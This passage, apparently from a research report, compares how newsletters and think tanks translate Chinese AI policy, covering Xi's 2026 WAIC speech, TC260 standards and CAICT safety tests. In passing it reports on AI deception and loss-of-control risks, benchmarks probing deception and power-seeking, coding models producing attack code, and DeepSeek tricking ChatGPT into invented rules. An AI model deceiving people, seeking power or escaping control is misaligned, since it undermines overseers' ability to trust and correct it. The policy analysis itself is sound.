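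This approach is considerably faster. The Sinocism version of the "another order" essay, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), carries the same label. Its listed source is a web page stamped 23:06 on 16 July, which is late morning in Washington if the time is Beijing's. Bishop quoted the essay and linked to the full translation in that day's issue. CSET, which used human translators, took three days to translate the much shorter Politburo readout of 2025.

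The volume of translations has also grown. On 22 July Bishop offered translations of four official texts from that day, covering an inspection tour of Tibet, two meetings of the foreign minister and the half-year budget figures. Besides the AI essay, the 16 July issue included several articles from *Qiushi* and the National Health Commission's advice on coping with the summer heat, which few newsletters would have paid a translator to translate. Not every link shows how the translation was made, but one man writing four issues a week could hardly translate this much by hand.

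An official English text of Xi's speech was available, so Sinocism's translation is useful mainly for comparison. It often follows the Chinese more closely than the official text does.

| Chinese | Official English | Sinocism |
|---|---|---|
| 当机器开始思考,人类如何与之相处? | "How to get along with thinking machines?" | "when machines begin to think, how are humans to get along with them?" |
| 安全如何保障? | "How to ensure security" | "how is safety to be guaranteed?" |
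| 当技术挑战伦理,治理如何跟上? | "How to tackle ethical challenges by technologies through adaptive governance?" | "When technology challenges ethics, how is governance to keep up?" |
| 共同繁荣 | "shared prosperity" | "common prosperity" |

In the third row, Xi raises a concern by asking how governance could keep up. Sinocism translates this as a question, while the official English supplies an answer, "adaptive governance". In the second row, either word is defensible because the sentence is about algorithms that take part in decisions.

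The last row shows how a correct literal translation can mislead. "Common prosperity" is the established English name of Xi's domestic campaign against inequality, 共同富裕 in Chinese. In Shanghai he used a different phrase, 共同繁荣, about countries prospering together. Sinocism's use of "common prosperity" for this phrase could lead someone who follows Chinese politics to think that Xi had brought his domestic slogan into a speech on global AI. An editor can easily miss this in a long text because the English reads smoothly.

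Jeffrey Ding wrote about this kind of error in 2024, when the models were much weaker, in an issue of ChinAI on whether AI had killed translation. The issue presented an essay by a professional English-to-Chinese translator, who had tested Google Translate and ChatGPT on a sentence from a research abstract about "limited evidence" that bilingual children are slower to learn to speak. Both produced a fluent Chinese sentence meaning that there was some evidence, but in academic English the phrase means that the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion. Ding thought her examples showed subtle limits of machine translation. Her test no longer shows what the models can do, but the mistake with "common prosperity" is similar, since the translation again has the right words but misses the convention behind them.

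The same translator compared AI to McDonald's, which is cheap, quick and good enough for many people, and predicted that most human translators would have to move to the luxury end of the trade or combine translation with other skills. Bishop in effect does the second. His subscribers pay for his knowledge of Chinese politics and his choice of texts, and Claude does much of the typing. Sinification's *Advantage Does Not Equal Victory* (2026), a monthly digest of Chinese debates prepared for Sinocism, is produced in a similar way. Its editors choose the articles and the points to stress, AI drafts the summaries, and the editors revise them.

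Human translators also make mistakes, such as the sentence missing from CSET's translation in 2025. Machine translation changes the amount of text each editor has to check. Sinocism's versions are good enough for a quick view of what Chinese media are arguing, but an argument that depends on one phrase needs checking against the Chinese beside it.

### The other four sources

On 17 July Concordia AI's newsletter announced Xi's attendance and invited readers to its safety forum at the conference. Gabriel Wagner wrote the newsletter's special edition, which appeared on 28 July, eleven days after the speech. Its headline, which referred to "key AI safety updates at WAIC, from President Xi to cybersecurity", presented the speech as safety news, while Bishop had discussed it as messaging to the world. A report on the forum followed in August. The forum's speakers included the Canadian AI scientist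 Yoshua Bengio and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University dean who has advised the government on AI ethics. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's founder, told the Shanghai-based outlet Sixth Tone that he was hearing more discussion of cybersecurity in China.

DigiChina held another forum, in which five specialists discussed the speech, WAICO, Kimi K3 and two government initiatives, one of them on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Samm Sacks of New America reported from the conference's smaller sessions, where speakers asked whether agents should have legal liability and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from manufacture to disposal.

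CSET was less useful for this speech because an official English version came out within hours. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest covering mid-May to 21 July, lists CSET translations of a draft policy on training datasets and a plan for AI in education, both more obscure than the speech.

Ding's July list of ten articles for ChinAI readers to vote on included nothing on WAIC, but its issue number suggests that it came out before the speech. One item reported CAICT's tests of AI agents. According to ChinAI's summary, the content the agents produced was mostly under control, but they showed high rates of harmful behaviour in other areas. These results are a better guide than the speech to what "inherent" risks look like in practice.

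The sources differed on how much Xi had promised about open source. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's forum, found his support notable because many people had speculated that Chinese companies would soon stop releasing their best models openly. Training is expensive, which gives companies a reason to charge for their models, and open release becomes riskier as models improve. Sheehan found only one line on the subject, similar to one in a 2023 Chinese initiative, and would have expected more if Beijing were fully committed. Some press reports went well beyond the speech. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) reported that Xi had vowed to challenge American dominance through open-source models, but he mentioned the United States only once, as the place where scientists first proposed the idea of AI.

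Sheehan's caution has held up well. By the end of October, Concordia AI was explaining new Chinese export controls on AI, though it added in its headline that they were "not the end of open weight". Xi's single sentence of encouragement in July was compatible with both the new controls and continued open-weight releases.

Commentators agreed more about WAICO, and most were sceptical. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection from the Asia Society (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan among its reported members, but no major Western democracy. Schaefer thought the offer to developing countries was more attractive than China's previous attempts to found technology organisations, which had mostly disappointed, but wanted to see a broader range of members. Sheehan pointed out that the Chinese word for the 5,000 training "opportunities", 名额, seems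 to mean places for individuals, so the programme could be very modest. He expected less follow-through than on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, because the government has less money. Alvin Wang Graylin, in the Asia Society collection, believed that China meant WAICO to rival the UN's work on AI, but that its programme of training and access to computing overlapped with the UN's aims. He therefore favoured taking part over a boycott.

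### The dispute over "loss of control"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, gave the boldest reading of the speech. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) puts the speech first in a list of Chinese statements and reports that Xi "warned that AI could escape human control". It quotes the official English version.

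The text supports much of this. In his second point Xi spoke explicitly of human control (人类控制), and in his closing lines he connected loss of control (失控) with the pace of AI itself. But the phrase "human control" is not new. Sheehan believes it first appeared in ethical norms that a government advisory committee published in 2021, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative included it in 2023. "Loss of control" is newer and less definite. Chinese officials also use it for industrial systems that go wrong, and "controllable" has at times meant a state's control over its technology. Sheehan gave a similar warning about the term "emergency response". China's first technical document on emergencies in generative AI was mainly about banned content, along with data, cybersecurity and tampering with models.

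Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a research institute in Berlin, doubted that Xi was thinking of alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want. In DigiChina's forum, she called this his first known mention of loss of control specifically about AI; in January, at another Politburo study session, he had applied the idea to future technologies in general. She thought he probably did mean AI systems going wrong, and that "inherent" risks might refer to flaws in how models are designed. But she also cited a party journal essay from the day before the speech, apparently the one Bishop translated, which raised the broader concern that people should keep their own judgement and power in an age of AI. A government could have that concern even if every system did what its makers intended.

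Arcesati and MIRI disagree less than they seem to. Xi warned about losing control of AI but did not explain how it might happen. MIRI's sentence is a fair paraphrase if it is not taken to mean that Xi shares MIRI's theory of the danger.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group focused more on the warning's place in the speech than on the definition. She wrote in DigiChina's forum that leaders had previously put safety at the end of their remarks or mentioned it in passing. Xi had now given it a prominent place, days after discussing it at a national science conference, which she saw as "a subtle but meaningful posture shift". The comparison with April 2025 supports her reading, since risk was the seventh of eight paragraphs then and the second of four points in Shanghai. The earlier speech, on 8 July, also supports it, because Xi called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword".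 Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) described this as a move from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

Lu attributed the shift to Chinese models having come close to the frontier, which makes their dangers harder to dismiss and gives Beijing a reason to reassure foreign customers. She left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic. Some of the emphasis may have been meant for the international audience in Shanghai, though it is harder to explain the 8 July speech to Chinese scientists that way.

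Based on what Chinese regulators and companies were doing, Graylin expected proposals about loss of control to win little support. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. The leading labs treated safety as compliance and already found the rules burdensome. He thought Washington would make more progress with proposals against criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. His co-author Paul Triolo met different people at the same conference, including a leading safety researcher who joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". On Sinica, Triolo and Sacks discussed how China's safety specialists had shifted their focus from bias and deepfakes towards weapons and loss of control.

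These accounts are consistent if the specialists are ahead of the companies and the regulators, and Graylin noted growing interest at some safety institutions. But his interviews took place in the days around the speech, before it could have had any effect. Sheehan expected people throughout the system to use Xi's words to win regulatory fights and research grants, and thought the closing lines could greatly help those who work on loss of control. On 10 September Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged that risk. Flagging the risk does not amount to accepting an American proposal, but it makes Graylin's account of the regulators seem less certain than it did in July.

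## Safety standards and institute reports, and who uses the translations

Analysts argued over what "loss of control" meant in Xi's speech. Standards and institute reports are less open to interpretation because they have to specify which training data a developer should reject or which questions an evaluator should ask. These documents are also long, and many have no official English version, so foreign readers depend on translators even more than they do for speeches.

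CSET, ChinAI and Concordia AI do most of the translation of safety standards and institute reports, and Bishop's newsletter, Sinocism, does little. A draft standard on data labelling seldom makes the headlines, and *China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), a reading list for AI governance researchers, describes Sinocism as general China news that covers AI when AI makes the headlines.

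### Four versions of one standard

TC260's safety requirements for generative AI have gone through four versions. The committee released a preliminary draft in October 2023 and the finished technical document on 29 February 2024. In May 2024 it published a draft national standard based on that document. The final standard is dated April 2025, became public in June and took effect in November.

CSET translated the first three. CSET (2025) found that the February document added a clause requiring a security assessment of the supply chain behind a model's hardware and software. In 2024, ChinAI also published a guide by guest writers Saad Siddiqui and Shao Heng on the changes between versions.

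CSET finished translating TC260's February technical document on 4 April 2024. The United States and Britain had founded AI safety institutes (AISIs) in late 2023, but China had not. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a policy paper from late 2024, identifies government-linked Chinese bodies that do similar work and recommends five of them as partners, including CAICT for evaluations and TC260 for standards. It cites CSET's translation when it describes the technical document, and mentions tests for bias, privacy violations and political control of output.

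The paper also reports that an initial draft of the technical document mentioned "long-term risks", such as deception by AI and the production of biological weapons, while the first draft of the national standard did not. It cites TC260's notice in Chinese for the national standard. CSET did not publish its English version of that draft until December 2024, so a researcher who relied on CSET's translations could not have made the comparison at the time.

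Even specialists describe the versions differently. Ng of Concordia AI placed the passage on long-term risks in the document that TC260 issued in February 2024, not in an earlier draft. If she is right, the omission looks more deliberate, because the committee dropped a passage it had already issued. Readers can check this in CSET's full text of the February document. Either way, the risks returned a few months later in TC260's governance framework.

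TC260 has since become a more obvious counterpart. In March 2026 it gave AI safety its own working group; the topic had previously shared one with subjects such as quantum computing. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, the chair is Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, and the vice-chairs include officials from the national cybersecurity emergency team and a police research institute. At the first meeting, Zhou asked the group to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. The priorities TC260 published a few days later were closer to current products and covered AI agents, guardrails, human-like chat services and personal data.

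### Translations that arrive after the final text

CSET's list gives the dates of both the Chinese texts and the translations, which makes the delays easy to measure.

| Chinese document | Published | CSET's translation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical document on generative AI safety | 29 February 2024 | 4 April 2024 | 5 weeks |
| Draft national standard on generative AI safety | 17 May 2024 | 5 December 2024 | 6½ months |
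| Guidelines for China's system of AI standards | 2 July 2024 | 1 October 2025 | 15 months |
| Draft standard on data annotation | 3 April 2024 | 28 October 2025 | Almost 19 months |
| Draft standard on training data | 3 April 2024 | 7 November 2025 | 19 months |

On 19 December 2025, CSET was still translating the final national standard, which had been in force since November. CSET's latest translation was of a draft from eighteen months before the standard took effect. Wagner and colleagues warn readers that this translation differs from the final standard, and link to the final text in Chinese and to a short analysis by Concordia AI, which had covered the final standard by the summer of 2025.

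CSET translated the two draft standards on data half a year after China had finalised both in April 2025. The drafts were the best it could offer, because in December it had still not found a public copy of either final text. CSET was partly responsible for the delay, since the drafts had been public for a year before China finalised the standards.

According to CSET's list, the standards body now often waits months to publish the full text of a new generative AI safety standard, which CSET calls a step backward in transparency. Nothing in the list suggests that the delays are aimed at foreigners, and it would take stronger evidence to show that China is deliberately closing its standards to them. Still, outside translators cannot start work on a standard until they can obtain the text.

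The same thing happened with China's rules on ethics reviews for AI research. China issued a final trial version in April 2026, and CSET later published a translation of the draft while it was still translating the final text. Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET* (2026) summarised the draft in detail. Ethics committees would generally have 30 days to decide on an application, or 72 hours in an emergency. Some systems would need a further expert review, including models able to mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous systems that make safety decisions. The article calls the text a draft but mentions the final version only in its last paragraph. The generative AI rules of 2023 changed a good deal between draft and final text, so readers should not quote the 30-day or 72-hour limits as Chinese law.

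Sinocism published its translation of the "another order" essay within a day, using Claude for the first draft. Standards are harder to translate that quickly because they are longer, and a wrong number or a "should" in place of a "must" changes what a company has to do. But translations of standards also have the longest delays, so machine drafts checked by an editor would save the most time there.

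Some texts are not translated. Wagner and colleagues can cite only the Chinese document for the industry ministry's three-year plans for AI safety standards. Researchers who don't read Chinese can machine-translate it, but only if they know it exists.

### CAICT's reports and tests

CAICT published a long safety report on 24 November 2025. Concordia AI summarised it soon afterwards in *AI Safety in China #24*. ChinAI published its translation on 16 March 2026, after readers voted for a related item. The two newsletters picked out different parts of the report.

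Concordia AI drew attention to how CAICT ranks risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. Data leaks from chatbots in some industries get medium priority because they are likely but not very severe. Loss of control over AGI and AGI becoming self-aware get "medium-low priority" because CAICT considers the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology immature. CAICT still wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation for these risks.

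CAICT gave loss of control a high score for severity and rated it "medium-low" overall mainly because of timing, so the rating doesn't show that Chinese experts dismiss the risk. The ranking was also soon out of date. In February 2026 CAICT released a new version of its safety benchmark, which added self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The tests that CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and *AI Safety in China #26* said it was unclear when the rest would follow.

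Ding's takeaways focus on the test results and omit the ranking. In July 2025 CAICT tested 15 coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.AI and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". ChinAI points out that most of the results are anonymous, so customers cannot use them to avoid the worst models. Concordia AI's summary has the more alarming figures. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of outputs could do real harm without any changes.

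The report also covers what a model is allowed to say. CAICT and the company Ant Group found that 6 per cent of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories, which they called a new type of "content security risk". The report uses the same word, 安全, for both cyberattacks and sensitive content. Concordia AI's annual survey, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), leaves out much of the "security" side, including data security and the protection of model weights. Its readers therefore see a smaller and more familiar part of what Chinese institutions mean by 安全.

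Translations of CAICT's original 2024 tests differ on one important word. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, CAICT checked models' answers for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations", which might indicate concern about loss of control. Ding translated the first category as "Appeal for power". The difference matters because seeking power is a standard example of loss of control, while asking for rights raises questions about a model's moral status. The Chinese words for "rights" (权利) and "power" (权力) sound the same and differ by one character, so a slip by CAICT or a translator could explain the discrepancy, and neither translation alone is enough to support a claim about what CAICT fears.

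Ding also translated the first half of a set of CAICT slides in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The four authors are affiliated with CAICT, the ministries of industry and public security, and an industry alliance. They list "value alignment lapses" (价值对齐失效), a worry also found in the West, under "unknown risks", and they cite a German research centre's paper on jailbreaks, an international list of weaknesses in language models and Stanford's AI Index. Some of the resemblance between Chinese and Western lists of risks comes from Chinese experts reading Western work, so the resemblance is weak evidence that they reached the same concerns independently.

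Ding's comments are useful because he checks what he translates. The slides describe a game of Chinese chess in which DeepSeek tricked ChatGPT into accepting invented rules. Ding thought the game was actually ordinary chess and pointed to a YouTube video of the match. The slides also warn about KawaiiGPT, a hacking tool that anyone could install in under five minutes. Ding added an outside analysis that found such tools technically underwhelming.

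In the summer of 2025 he wrongly concluded that CAICT's benchmark had shrunk to little more than tests for hallucination, and he repeated the claim when he translated the slides. He withdrew it in March 2026 because he had missed the tests of coding models. Wagner and colleagues' reading list recommends the 2025 issue, so researchers who follow the list will find the claim but not the correction.

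### Documented use and claimed influence

The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research institute of the US Department of the Air Force, distributes DigiChina's work. It recommends DigiChina on its *In Their Own Words* page and links to nine of its translations. With DigiChina's permission, it also reposted the English text of China's 2017 AI development plan, which it thought would particularly interest its readers. This does not show that any decision depended on the translation.

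Citations in research papers are a better guide to who uses the translations. Of the first 35 notes in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, two cite CSET, one of them for a translation, and two cite Concordia AI, one for a video of a speech and the other for a call for case studies. None cites Sinocism, ChinAI or DigiChina, and several cite Chinese originals directly.

Carnegie's specialists also read the Chinese. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) print Xi's Chinese words beside the English when they mention his April 2025 warning about risk. They call TC260's text "Security Requirements", where CSET uses "Safety", and correctly label it a draft for the period they discuss. They also acknowledge using language models for preliminary desk research. These models may take over some of the searching that newsletters used to do for such specialists.

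Wagner and colleagues recommend all five sources. Their list includes about ten issues or translations from ChinAI, five items from DigiChina and five CSET translations, and it relies on Concordia AI throughout the parts on governance and safety. Sinocism has only one entry, for the newsletter as a whole.

On this evidence, Sinocism is widely read but seldom cited. Citation counts probably understate its influence, because a researcher who learns of a speech from Bishop will usually cite the speech, and most of his issues are behind a paywall. Readership figures do not measure how readers used the information.

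Concordia AI makes more specific claims. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, by May 2024 it had briefed more than a dozen organisations on the first edition of its survey, including the Washington think tanks Brookings and CSIS, Google DeepMind, the Tony Blair Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Tse also shared the survey with people at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. These claims are plausible but self-reported. They show access to influential people, and none of the five named organisations is a government.

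American officials may want other documents. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on 18 November 2026. Two of the ten chapters cover China's technology ambitions, one on turning data into "assets and ammunition" and the other on controlling AI "from wafer to weights". No chapter title mentions AI safety. The report's focus is closer to CSET's interests than to Concordia AI's.

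Thompson (2026) began work on *How China Thinks About AI* after noticing that people in the AI industry kept defending American strategy with claims about China while admitting they were no experts on the country. Thompson, a journalist, spent two weeks calling and emailing a dozen experts, including Sheehan and the founder of ChinaTalk, and read the primary sources they sent him. Translators can influence an article like this through the experts it relies on, without being mentioned in it.

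### Several citations, one translation

Members of the same small group often recommend one another's work. Concordia AI's 2024 survey mentions Ding's recommendation of it in ChinAI as a sign of its standing, and Concordia AI's newsletter has recommended ChinAI's issue on the CAICT tests. Wagner, who helped compile the reading list, works for Concordia AI, and his co-compiler Siddiqui has written for ChinAI. Ding and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI commented on drafts of the list. Its praise for Concordia AI and ChinAI is therefore not independent, though the list names everyone involved and some overlap is hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists.

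The translations overlap as well. DigiChina published the English version of the scholars' 2023 model AI law, which was translated jointly by Ng and Zhou of Concordia AI, Ben Murphy of CSET and two others. A paper that cites all three organisations on that law may rely on only one translation.

DigiChina based its forum on CSET's translation of the April 2025 Politburo readout, and Wagner and colleagues list the same translation as a primary source. Because the translation has a known fault, researchers who follow that list will also miss Xi's admission of weakness, and seeing the translation cited twice will not alert them to the problem.
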